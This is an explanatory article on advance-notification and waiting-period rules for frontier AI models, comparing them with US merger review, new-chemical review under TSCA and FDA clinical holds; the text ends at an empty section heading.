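# Advance notification and waiting periods before frontier AI models are trained or released

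## What a notice-and-wait rule consists of

In AI regulation, advance notification is a developer's duty to tell a government about a very capable AI model before training or releasing it. Under a notice-and-wait rule, the developer must also wait a fixed number of days after giving notice, and may then go ahead unless the government has objected. The closest precedent is US merger review. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the antitrust agencies and wait before closing the deal. For AI, a 2023 US executive order required reports on training runs but imposed no waiting period. A June 2026 order invited developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access, and bills from late 2026 would make that access mandatory.

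### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early white paper on how governments might regulate such models, includes danger in its definition. It defines them as highly capable models that *could* pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by letting a non-expert design a biological weapon. The word "could" matters because a rule that applies before release has to apply before anyone knows for certain what the model can do.

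Developers create a model through a training run, a computation that usually takes weeks or months and produces a very large file of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2×10²¹ FLOP and the later GPT-4 at about 2×10²⁵, ten thousand times as much.

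Once a model exists, its developer will normally run capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something dangerous, such as find and exploit software flaws. Internal use is the developer's own use of the model before anyone outside the company has access. Release means giving outsiders access, either through a paid service or by publishing the weights. (Developers often let a few trusted partners in before the general public, so release can come in stages.)

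Many laws and company policies use the word "deployment", which is ambiguous. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines it as releasing a system as a model, an application or a service. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found it unclear whether Amazon's promise not to deploy a model past certain danger thresholds without safeguards covered Amazon's own use. Drafters can avoid this ambiguity by naming both internal use and deployment. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft of June 2026, would require developers to publish how they make decisions about each, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

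### Five choices

A notice-and-wait rule has to specify five things: what event triggers the notice, what the notice must contain, how long the developer waits, what happens if the government doesn't respond, and what the government must do to object. The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, is a useful example because it covers all five. The details below come from *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, published by the trade news site MeriTalk.

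The trigger could be a planned training run, the start of internal use, the first release, or a large change to a model already on the market. The choice of trigger limits how drafters can define the models the rule covers. Before a training run there is no model to test, so the threshold has to be something the developer can estimate in advance, usually training compute. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* gives this as the main advantage of compute, since developers can learn early whether the rule applies. The 2023 US order set its threshold for general-purpose models at 10²⁶ operations, while the EU's AI Act presumes high capability from 10²⁵. The weakness, as the same paper explains, is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold catches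 fewer of the dangerous models each year.

A rule that takes effect at release can use the finished model's measured abilities. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reported that the June 2026 order directs federal agencies to identify covered models through a classified benchmarking process. These measurements are closer to what regulators care about, but a developer may need the government to tell it whether the rule applies. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework* to combine a threshold of more than 10²⁵ FLOP with either $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending, and perhaps to add a capability threshold later.

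Updates complicate the trigger further, since developers revise their models all the time. Under the Gottheimer–Lawler bill, the duty applies before a covered model's initial release and again before deployment of a substantially modified version. The meaning of "substantial" therefore determines how often a company must wait. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes compulsory testing, calls for clear thresholds for when a later version needs a new evaluation, so that the process does not discourage gradual release.

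A notice can range from a short statement to access to the model itself. Belfield describes a modest starting point, in which companies report planned training runs, the security around the weights and the results of their own safety tests. He suggests that this could grow into a "safety case", a structured argument that the training run is acceptably safe. Regulators already require safety cases for nuclear power plants. Under the Gottheimer–Lawler bill, developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, access to the model as well as information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. Reviewers with only documents can use the waiting period to check the developer's reasoning, but they need access to the model to run their own capability evaluations. Drafters also need to settle when a notice counts as complete, because if the clock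 starts only once the government accepts the filing, developers under a 30-day limit may wait much longer than 30 days after they file.

The waiting periods under discussion are fairly short. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a Washington lobbying firm, a May 2026 draft of the June order would have given the government up to 90 days of access, some industry officials pushed for 14, and the signed order allows up to 30. This access is voluntary, so a developer can cut it short without breaking the law. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill would set a 30-day wait, with a possible extension of 30 more days. An extension gives the government more time for hard cases without delaying every easy one, provided officials don't extend by habit.

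The next component is the default at expiry, the legal result if the period ends and the government has said nothing. Under the Gottheimer–Lawler bill, the developer may deploy if the government does not finish its review on time. OpenAI wants the same default for evaluations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests frontier models. Under its proposal, the developer could deploy without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware. Khan (2026) critiqued that proposal provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and suggested a time-limited extension when CAISI misses a deadline, at least where funding does not keep up with the testing load.

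Readers of these proposals most easily overlook the choice of what it takes to object. At one extreme, OpenAI's plan allows no objection. CAISI would evaluate and recommend but could not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. Khan considers this hardly a gate, and closer to a government testing team with a disclosure requirement. Under the Gottheimer–Lawler bill, by contrast, deployment would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, which would make the agency's written advice nearly as binding as an order.

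Anthropic's framework sets no fixed waiting period, but it suggests several possible limits on an agency's power to object. The agency might have to sue for a remedy instead of imposing one. It might be able to act only on listed violations, such as a missing risk report, an unqualified outside evaluator, or a finding that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards, and not on its own suspicion of risk. Developers could also challenge a remedy in an expedited court review. For imminent dangers, the framework allows temporary measures that lapse unless a court upholds them. Who has to sue matters for much the same reason as the default at expiry does. The model stays off the market during the case if the developer must sue to lift an objection, whereas release becomes more likely if the government must sue and hesitates.

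### Three families of rule

The choices about waiting and silence sort the proposals into three families.

| Family | When the developer may proceed | If the government stays silent | Who bears the cost of a slow regulator | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification-only duty | At once | Nothing changes | The public, which gets no check before release | Training-run reports under the 2023 US order |
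| Notice-and-wait rule | When the waiting period ends, unless the government has objected | The developer may proceed | The public, which gets a model that nobody finished checking | US merger review; the American AI Security Act |
| Approval rule | When the government says yes | The developer keeps waiting | The developer and its customers | Preapproval of training runs, as Belfield describes it |

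Belfield sketches how a requirement to notify regulators of training runs could grow into compulsory risk assessment and then preapproval, which he compares with the permission that regulators already require for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. Notification alone is the lightest of the three because it never delays anyone. Notice-and-wait is harder to distinguish from approval because the two work identically when no problems arise.

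Suppose that a proper review of a model takes 20 days and the waiting period is 30. Under either a notice-and-wait rule or an approval rule, the government clears the model or objects on day 20. Now suppose that the review takes 50 days because half the testing staff have left. Under a notice-and-wait rule, the developer may release the model after day 30 with 20 days of testing undone, which exposes the public to any danger those tests would have found. Under an approval rule, the developer must wait until day 50. The public is safer, but the developer loses 20 days of sales and possibly its lead over a competitor, and users go without a product that may well have been harmless. A 30-day extension to the notice-and-wait period, if the government asks for it in time, would also allow the review to be finished at the developer's expense, but the wait would end by day 60 at the latest, whereas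 an approval rule sets no final date.

The main difference is what happens by default when the waiting period expires, which determines who bears the burden of a slow regulator. An official whose approval is required can avoid blame for a disaster by taking a little longer, at no personal loss, while a developer that needs only silence has less reason to help an overworked tester finish. This second problem is Khan's central objection to OpenAI's deadline, because the rule binds least when CAISI is most overloaded. She puts the funding implied by the Great American AI Act at roughly $100 million a year and expects scarce expert staff, more than computing power, to be the bottleneck. Still, she sees legitimate value in keeping a single government censor from standing between a company and its release. A fixed deadline with a real power to object is an attempt to provide some government review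 and some protection against such a censor, and how well it works depends heavily on whether the government can finish in time.

### The case for acting before release, and the case against

Much of the argument for an early check is that some releases cannot be undone. A company can switch off a model it offers as a paid service, but once it publishes the weights, copies spread beyond its control and, as Khan observes, it can no longer see what goes wrong.

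Misuse can also begin the day a model is released. Anderljung and colleagues argued that dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly and go undetected, and that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is widely used. Penalties and lawsuits come after the harm is done, which is why OpenAI, in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, wants federal testing to shift the emphasis toward prevention.

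Belfield wrote that, until recently, governments heard about a new frontier model only when the company announced it, unless the company chose to tell them earlier. Advance notice gives officials time to prepare, even if they never object.

The most obvious objection to a notice-and-wait rule is the delay. President Trump called off the signing of the May 2026 draft over concerns that it "could dull America's edge on AI technology", according to the technology news site The Next Web. The order he signed in June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens with a refusal to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation". A fixed waiting period limits the delay, though even 30 days may hurt a company in a close race.

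Early access also creates a risk of leaks. Each additional office with access to an unreleased model is another place from which a spy or a careless employee could leak it, along with the developer's trade secrets. The June order makes government access subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements, according to the wording quoted in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

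Some critics worry more about political discretion, because officials who can hold back a model can use that power to reward or punish a company. In June 2026 the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public, then rescinded the controls by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan group in Congress demanding to know the legal basis. That episode did not involve a notice-and-wait rule, and it can be read either as a warning against giving the government such power or as a reason to limit the power to listed grounds and a fixed period.

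Finally, the tests may be too weak to justify the wait. Khan points out that evaluators have no agreed method for measuring loss of control or how much AI systems are speeding up AI development. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks, so relying on them may create a false sense of safety. Similarly, if a model gets through 30 days without an objection, buyers could think it is safer than anyone has shown it to be.

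## Merger review under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act

Long before the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, US law prohibited mergers that would substantially lessen competition, but companies did not have to wait for the government before merging, and the government often did not know about their plans. Two agencies enforce the law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ). The economist Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* recalls that Senator Philip Hart, one of the Act's sponsors, said in 1975 that the agencies could learn of pending mergers only by reading the press, so they might well miss a deal that the *Wall Street Journal* missed. Belfield made a similar complaint that governments heard about new AI models from company announcements.

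### Why Congress acted

The El Paso Natural Gas case dominated the debate in Congress. El Paso was the sole supplier of gas to California. Pacific Northwest Pipeline had a line running north from New Mexico and wanted to sell its surplus gas to Californian customers, so El Paso bought the company. The DOJ sued and took seven years to win in the Supreme Court, which ruled the purchase illegal and ordered El Paso to give up the company "without delay". The separation took another ten years. In a speech for the Act's twentieth anniversary, Baer (1996), who ran the FTC's Bureau of Competition, cited an estimate that El Paso made $10 million for every year it kept Pacific Northwest. That comes to about $170 million over the seventeen years.

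The lesson for other companies was to close fast and quietly and then drag out the lawsuit. Lawyers called these deals "midnight mergers". Between 1956 and 1971 the government challenged 167 mergers but asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that freezes a deal while the case is heard, in only 50 of them. Baer infers that the agencies found out about nearly 70% of the problem mergers too late to stop them. (That is an inference. The government may have had other reasons not to ask in some of those cases.)

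Winning in court later didn't help much. The government won about 90% of its merger cases in roughly that period, but Professor Elzinga judged the remedy unsuccessful or deficient in 90% of the cases he examined. In three of the four successful cases, the government had stopped the merger before it closed. By the time a court ordered a break-up, the merged company had usually combined the two workforces, sold or replaced equipment and retired a brand, so there was no longer a second company to restore.

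The FTC's experience before the Act is especially relevant to AI. In 1969 the agency set up its own premerger notification programme, but it had no power to make companies wait. According to Baer, even when staff learned of a deal in advance, the companies could close it before the review was finished, so they had an incentive to delay handing over information. This was a notification-only duty, as defined earlier, and it failed because it had no waiting period. Baer led the office that benefited from the stronger law, so he was not a neutral source, but the incentives he describes are clear.

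### From filing to closing

The Act (15 U.S.C. § 18a) prohibits a company from buying shares or assets above a certain value until the required notices have been filed and the waiting period has ended. The statute sets thresholds of $50 million and $200 million, adjusted each year for economic growth. Hughes Hubbard's *FTC Announces New HSR Thresholds* gives the 2026 figures as $133.9 million and $535.5 million. Between those two values, a deal generally needs a filing only if one party has at least $267.8 million in sales or assets and the other has at least $26.8 million. Above the higher value, the size of the companies doesn't matter.

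Some deals are exempt whatever their value. Certain bank mergers, for example, are exempt because a banking regulator already has to approve them. So US law requires approval for some mergers, and notice and a waiting period for most other large ones.

In most deals, the buyer and seller each file a form with both agencies. The FTC's *What Is the Premerger Notification Program?* (2024) lists the contents: financial statements, internal documents that evaluate the deal, and the lines of business where the companies overlap. The buyer pays a fee. The companies also swear that they have signed a contract or letter of intent and that they intend to complete the deal, which keeps the agencies from reviewing hypothetical deals. The agencies must keep the filing confidential and normally don't even disclose that it exists.

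The clock starts when both complete filings arrive. An incomplete form can delay the start, so FTC staff check each one and tell the companies about errors. The waiting period is then 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer, in which the buyer offers shareholders cash for their shares directly. During this time the agencies decide which of them will investigate, if either sees a need. That agency then has three options:

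- It can end the waiting period early, if a company has asked for this and both agencies are satisfied.
- It can do nothing and let the period run out.
- It can issue a second request, a demand for more documents and data, which extends the wait.

After a second request, the waiting period lasts until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied (10 days after the buyer complies, in a cash tender offer). Suppose two companies file on 1 March. Without a second request, they could close once the waiting period ends on 31 March. But on 28 March the FTC sends them one, and they need four months to collect the documents. They comply on 28 July, and the extended waiting period ends on 27 August. The process has taken almost six months, including the four months spent collecting documents.

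Congress deliberately made the second waiting period start only once the company has complied with the request for information. Baer credits this with a level of cooperation that the agencies rarely see after a deal has closed, since a company that stalls prolongs its own wait. If the extension had a fixed length and started whether or not the company had answered, companies would benefit from stalling.

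The statute also limits the demands an agency can make on companies. A company that considers a second request too burdensome can petition a senior official with no direct responsibility for the case. The agency can extend the waiting period only once on its own authority. Any further extension requires a court order or the companies' consent. According to FTC guidance, companies sometimes agree to more time in the hope of settling without a lawsuit.

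A company that closes a deal early or never files faces a penalty for each day of the violation. The daily maximum was originally $10,000. JD Supra's *FTC's 2026 Adjustments to HSR Filing Thresholds* (2026) put the inflation-adjusted figure at $53,088 early in 2026. The largest penalty for failing to file is $12 million, according to the FTC. The medical device company Edwards agreed to pay $10 million for buying JC Medical without notice, and the seller, Genesis MedTech, agreed to pay the other $2 million.

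Agencies do not approve mergers under this procedure. The companies may close once the waiting period ends unless a court has intervened. To stop them, the agency has to sue and persuade a federal judge to grant an injunction, so an official who dislikes a deal but can't prove a case has no lawful way to block it. Under the statute, an agency's failure to act during the waiting period does not bar a challenge "at any time" afterwards. The government can therefore miss the deadline and still sue years later, though it would then have to undo a completed merger, as in El Paso.

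### How often the government objects

The agencies' latest annual report covers the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The figures below come from the FTC's announcement, the DOJ's announcement (2026) and two outside summaries, American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back* (2026) and the law firm memo by Ciani-Dausch, Belin and Hart (2026), *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration*.

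| Stage | Deals, fiscal year 2025 | Share of reviewable deals |
|---|---|---|
| Companies filed | 2,006 | – |
| Agencies had authority to issue a second request | 1,944 | 100% |
| An agency opened an initial investigation | about 190 | 9.7% |
| An agency issued a second request | 41 | 2.1% |
| An agency took some enforcement action | 18 | 0.9% |
| An agency began litigation | 5 | 0.3% |

(The last two rows don't follow strictly from the ones above, because an action can concern a deal from an earlier year, and one of the 18 was not reported under the Act at all.)

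Of the 13 actions that did not go to litigation, five ended in settlements, four with the companies abandoning the deal, and four with the companies restructuring it after the DOJ raised concerns. The threat of a lawsuit is evidently often enough to make companies change or abandon a deal. The agencies were also less active than the year before, when they issued 59 second requests and took 32 enforcement actions. The American Action Forum calculates that the share of deals facing action in 2025 was the lowest since 2005.

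It is harder to establish how long an investigation lasts after a second request, because the agencies announce the outcomes of relatively few investigations. Akin's *Agency Time Report Vol. 5* (2026) uses a dataset that the law firm built to fill this gap. The next edition (Akin, 2026) found that review times were still falling in 2026.

The agencies used to grant between 73% and 81% of requests for early termination of the waiting period. In February 2021 they suspended the practice, calling the suspension temporary, and didn't resume it until February 2025. For those four years, companies with harmless deals waited the full period, and the statute gave them no remedy because early termination is entirely at the agencies' discretion. In fiscal 2025 the agencies granted only 29% of requests, although the suspension covered several months of that year. An AI developer would be unwise to count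 on early termination if officials were free to suspend it.

### What happened when Congress exempted smaller deals

A low rate of objection could mean that the Act catches little, or that companies don't propose illegal mergers when they know that someone will look. The best evidence comes from Congress's decision in 2000 to raise the minimum reporting threshold from $15 million to $50 million, effective the next year. As *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* describes, this exempted a large group of deals all at once.

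Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used the change as a natural experiment. His method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change over the same period in an unaffected group, which helps separate the effect of the new threshold from general booms and slumps in mergers. Among the newly exempt deals, antitrust investigations fell almost to zero, even though the exemption did not change which mergers were illegal. Mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to the reduced scrutiny, which supports the second story, that the filing requirement had been deterring deals that never appeared in enforcement statistics.

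Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, fairly objected that more mergers between competitors need not mean worse outcomes for customers. Some of those deals may have been efficient, and the old rule may have deterred good mergers along with bad ones.

Wollmann later studied harm from acquisitions of US dialysis clinics. Patients need treatment several times a week and use clinics nearby, so buying a single rival can create a local monopoly at a price far below the reporting threshold. Medicare sets most of the prices, so any harm should appear in the quality of care. Between 1996 and 2017 about 4,000 clinics changed hands, and only about half of these acquisitions were reportable. The FTC forced a sale of the clinic in close to 90% of the reportable purchases that would have produced a highly concentrated local market, but almost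 never did so for exempt purchases, even when they left one provider in town. After the exempt purchases that most reduced competition, patient survival fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and hospitalization rose by 4 points from 64%.

He then built a model of the industry to estimate what would have happened if every dialysis deal had been reportable. The estimated benefits were about $2.1 billion, and the agency's extra costs were about $10 million. The ratio is so large partly because the model leaves out what companies would spend on filing, and because the benefits are mostly lives saved, which he converts into dollars. Dialysis is also an unusually local business. Still, the gap between 90% and nearly zero for similar purchases doesn't depend on the model, and it is hard to explain except by whether the FTC knew in time.

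The comparison is between filing and not filing, though, and filing under the Act always comes with a waiting period, so we can't use it to work out how much of the effect notice alone would have had. The only evidence on notice alone is the failed programme of 1969, which is weaker.

### Avoiding the filing

Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021) presents research on this behaviour, which found that more deals than expected fall just under the reporting line. That is the pattern one would see if some buyers were setting the price or structure of a deal to escape review. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* looks at the stock market instead and finds that, when a merger falls below the threshold, both the buyer and its competitors gain more than they do around other mergers. The competitors'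 gain is the suspicious part. A merger that only made the buyer more efficient should hurt its rivals, whereas a merger that softened competition would help them all. (Rivals' shares can also rise because investors expect them to be bought next, so this is suggestive and no more.)

The crudest way to avoid filing is to split one purchase into several that are each too small to require notice. The FTC looks at the substance of a deal and treats such splitting as a violation, citing a 1996 case against Sara Lee.

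Premerger review can miss transactions that transfer much of a company's value without transferring the company itself. In December 2025 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, took a non-exclusive licence to technology from Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models, and hired Groq's founder and other senior staff. Press reports put the price at around $20 billion, roughly 150 times the 2026 filing threshold. Groq continued as a separate company. The Act covers purchases of voting securities and assets. Hiring people is neither, and lawyers generally don't treat a non-exclusive licence as the purchase of an asset, because the owner can still license the same technology to others. Filings are confidential, so outsiders can't tell from the deal's structure alone whether the companies filed anyway. The agencies could still investigate or sue, but companies making a deal of this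 form need not notify them in advance.

An AI rule would have similar gaps wherever a legally defined event, rather than the risk that concerned the drafters, triggered the notice requirement. If only "release" required notice, a developer could give a model to a dozen large customers and call them "partners" in testing. If the trigger were training compute, a developer could plan a training run to finish just under the threshold.

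### The longer form and the court that struck it down

A short deadline also makes the contents of the first notice more important. When the FTC (2023) proposed a longer merger form, it called its deadlines for initial review "extraordinarily short". The more information companies have to supply when they file, the less staff need to find out during the rest of the 30-day waiting period.

The new form took effect in February 2025. Skadden's *Federal District Court in Texas Tosses FTC's 2025 HSR Filing Rules* (2026) reports the FTC's estimate that companies would need 105 hours on average to complete it, up from 37 for the old one. Every filer would have to do the extra work, including the roughly 98% whose deals never draw a second request. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, and on 12 February 2026 a federal judge in Texas vacated the rule. The Act lets the FTC require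 information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether a merger may be illegal, and the court held that the agency had exceeded its authority.

An appeals court refused to suspend the ruling while the FTC appealed, so the old form came back, although companies may still use the new one. Ciani-Dausch and colleagues note that both agencies, now under a president who favours lighter regulation, still consider the old form inadequate. In March 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on a replacement. Congress could spare an AI agency some of this trouble by writing the contents of the notice into the statute, but the list would soon go out of date.

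### How well the analogy holds

Among the AI proposals described so far, the Gottheimer–Lawler bill is closest to the Act's design because it sets a fixed waiting period and lets the developer proceed when it ends. But the NSA's recommendations would largely bind the developer, whereas companies don't have to obey an antitrust agency until a judge agrees with it. On this point, merger review is closer to Anthropic's suggestion that an agency might have to sue for a remedy, and to some AI bills from late 2026 that require a court order.

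The agencies receive about 2,000 merger filings a year and can concentrate on a few dozen because the rest are easy to clear from paperwork. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and each new model might deserve the equivalent of a second request. That caseload would be manageable, but screening would save little work, since there may not be many harmless filings to clear quickly. Handling 2,000 filings also gives merger officials an established practice that a company can point to if it is treated differently. With only five developers, each decision could look like a favour or a punishment, and there would be few comparable cases to prove otherwise.

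The lack of a legal standard for AI models seems to be the most serious weakness in the analogy. The 1976 Act gave the agencies time to enforce a prohibition dating from 1914, and did not itself make any merger illegal. Baer recalls that Congress blamed the failures on weak enforcement machinery, not on the standard. Judges also had decades of cases to work from. US federal law has no comparable rule on which AI models are too dangerous to release. A bill that copied only the waiting period would give officials 30 days to study a model but no legal basis for challenging its release in court. Drafters therefore have to write a standard as well, or rely on an agency's judgement instead, as the Gottheimer–Lawler bill largely does with the NSA's. A new standard would be vague at first, and companies could not use past cases to predict outcomes the way merger lawyers do.

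Companies in a merger swear that they have a definite agreement, and they have to file again if they don't complete it within a year after the waiting period ends. An AI developer, by contrast, may still be adjusting a model and its safeguards in the week before release, and will keep changing both afterwards. The version the government tested might therefore differ from the one customers use.

AI drafters could borrow the Act's method for handling gradual acquisitions. A buyer who acquires shares in stages files on crossing a set level of ownership, and can then keep buying for five years without a new filing until it reaches the next level. An AI rule could likewise require a new notice only when an updated model crossed a further step in measured capability, so developers could release minor updates without one. But capability is harder to measure than share ownership, and competent testers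 may disagree about whether a model has become better at finding software flaws.

Congress wanted mergers reviewed before closing because merged companies are so hard to separate. That reason applies more strongly to published weights, which are even harder to recall, and less strongly to a model that its developer hosts and can switch off. The Act also lets the government challenge a merger after the waiting period ends. A similar rule for AI would be a real safeguard for hosted models but almost worthless for published ones, which is an argument for giving published weights a longer wait.

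A 30-day delay is often tolerable in a merger because the companies have financing and contracts to arrange in the meantime. The same delay may do more harm in a race between AI developers. A model held for nearly six months, as in the worked example above, could be out of date before anyone was allowed to buy it. A developer facing that long a wait after a second request might abandon the release without the government having to prove its case, as the parties to four mergers abandoned their deals in fiscal 2025.

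## What new chemicals and drug trials show about deadlines and silence

Since 1976, companies have been allowed to complete a merger if regulators say nothing during the waiting period. Congress set the same default for new industrial chemicals that year, but reversed it in 2016 while keeping the official review period at 90 days. Comparing chemical reviews before and after 2016 is therefore close to a test of the default. Human drug trials may still begin if the regulator says nothing for 30 days. Drug regulation has also prompted a long dispute over whether deadlines make reviewers careless.

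### New chemicals from 1976 to 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers chemicals used in industry and consumer products, but not food, drugs, cosmetics or pesticides, which have their own laws. A company that wanted to make a new chemical generally had to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a premanufacture notice at least 90 days beforehand. If the EPA did nothing in that time, the company could start production.

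The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the system in *Chemical Regulation* (2005). A notice had to describe the chemical, the production process, the expected volume, the intended uses and the likely exposure, and include any test data the company already had. But the Act did not require companies to test anything before filing, and EPA officials told GAO that companies typically didn't. Because companies had to hand over any worrying results, they had a reason not to test.

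With so little data, EPA staff had to predict toxicity. They compared each new molecule with similar ones already tested, and used scientific models to fill the gaps. The comparison works only if a suitable tested molecule exists, and GAO found that the models were not always accurate, especially for general health effects. The EPA believed its models raised false alarms more often than they missed real dangers, though it based this on limited validation studies.

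The EPA could require tests by rule, but it first had to find that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies would make it in large quantities with substantial exposure. It also had to find that the existing data were insufficient. So officials often needed some evidence of danger before they could demand more data. About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when reviews began in 1979, and by 2005 the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of them.

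The reviews of new chemicals still had some effect. By 2005 the EPA had reviewed more than 40,000 submissions, and GAO later testified that the reviews had led to some action to reduce the risks of over 3,600 chemicals. That is roughly 9%, far more than the 2% of mergers that draw a second request, although "some action" may be a much milder step. For the other 91%, the EPA's silence could mean that reviewers thought a chemical was safe or that they lacked the data to make a case against it, and the company could go ahead either way.

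A notice could also go out of date. After the review, a company could increase production or sell the chemical for new uses without telling the EPA, unless the agency had issued a special rule for that chemical. It issued such rules for only a small percentage of chemicals. Outsiders had little chance of catching what the EPA missed, because about 95% of notices contained information the company claimed was confidential.

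### The same 90 days with the opposite default

Since the 2016 amendments, the EPA has had to make a formal determination on each new chemical's risk before anyone may manufacture it. This turned a notice-and-wait rule into an approval rule, though the EPA kept its 90-day deadline.

The EPA typically met that 90-day deadline less than 10% of the time, GAO reported. According to National Law Review, the figure comes from 1,163 reviews completed between 2017 and 2022, and between 53% and 90% of reviews took 181 days or more. In fiscal 2025 the EPA received 154 premanufacture notices and disposed of 135, including 21 that companies withdrew or the agency declared invalid, so the queue grew again, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell's *B&C's 2026 Forecast For U.S. Federal And International Chemical Regulatory Policy* (2026). National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports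 that the EPA had reduced its backlog slightly by the middle of 2026, but its authority to collect fees from companies was due to expire at the end of September.

The amendments also gave officials more work, so the slowdown cannot be attributed simply to the fact that silence no longer counts as permission. Under the old rule, staff could clear a harmless chemical by letting the 90 days run out. Now they have to reach a formal finding on every chemical. The EPA told GAO (2023) that a lack of resources was the main reason it missed deadlines.

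Thin or confusing filings add to the delay. The EPA says on its statistics page that when a company sends more information partway through a review, staff may have to redo some or all of the risk assessment. One manufacturer told GAO that it didn't know what to submit because the EPA's guidance dated from 1997, according to Manufacturing Dive. Gaps in a notice now mainly hurt the company, which gives it a reason to fill them, whereas before 2016 they mainly hurt the public because the review period kept running.

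The new default may also have discouraged companies from developing new chemicals, but this is hard to measure. GAO reported in 2005 that over 700 new chemicals entered commerce each year, far more than the 154 notices in fiscal 2025. Some of the difference may come from companies using exemptions, such as the one for low-volume chemicals, and comparing two dates can't separate the effect of the 2016 amendments from other changes in the industry.

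Companies now have a strong interest in how fast the EPA works. The American Chemistry Council (2026), an industry association, runs a public tracker of the backlog. In early 2026, Republican majorities on House and Senate committees published draft bills that would speed up reviews of some categories and limit suspensions of the review period, according to Mondaq's *The Chemical Compound* (2026). Democrats raised many concerns. Under the old default, a late review did companies no harm, so they had much less reason to campaign for a faster agency or help pay for one.

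### Thirty days before a human trial

US law generally bans companies from shipping unapproved drugs. To test one on people, a company or researcher (the "sponsor") files an investigational new drug application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. The sponsor may then ship the drug for clinical trials, under the exemption in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*.

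A hold is an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one under way. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, nobody may receive the drug if the trial hasn't started, and the sponsor may not recruit new subjects if it has. Patients already in the trial normally stop taking the drug, although the FDA may let them continue if the likely benefit outweighs the risk, according to NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024).

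The FDA can put an early trial on hold if it would expose subjects to an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators are unqualified, if the information for investigators is misleading or materially incomplete, or if the application doesn't contain enough information to assess the risks. It can put a later trial, which tests whether a drug works, on hold for the same reasons or because the design clearly can't answer that question.

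The main difference from the old chemicals rule is that an FDA reviewer can impose a hold because information is missing. An EPA reviewer who received no data had to build a case from models and analogies before the 90 days ran out. Under the FDA rule, a sponsor that skips the animal studies gains nothing by waiting for day 30.

Holds are fairly uncommon. Awesome Capital (2024), a blog and so a weak source, reposted figures from an FDA analysis of 956 cancer products whose sponsors applied between 2014 and 2017. The FDA put 75 of them, about 8%, on hold. Two-thirds of those holds came before the first phase of human testing, usually over safety, dosing plans or who could take part.

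The same post gives the *Wall Street Journal*'s count for all drugs, which was 747 holds in 2022, up from an average of 557 a year between 2011 and 2016. Between 2014 and 2021 holds rose by 66% and applications by 43%, so the number of holds per application rose by about 16%. (Dividing holds by applications doesn't give the share of drugs stopped, because one application can cover several trials and the FDA can halt a trial at any stage.)

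A sponsor can get a hold lifted by fixing the problem and sending the FDA a written response. The FDA must answer a request to remove the hold within 30 calendar days, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018). *Investigational new drugs submitted to the Food and Drug Administration*, a review of FDA letters about cell and gene therapies, found similar deficiencies across applications, which suggests that clearer instructions could prevent some holds.

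This success carries over to other fields only to a limited extent. US drug law lets a first human trial begin if the FDA stays silent, but such a trial usually exposes a small number of people who have consented and whom doctors are watching, and the FDA can stop it later if something goes wrong. The company can't sell the drug to everyone else until the FDA approves it, and silence never counts as approval.

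### Do deadlines make reviewers careless?

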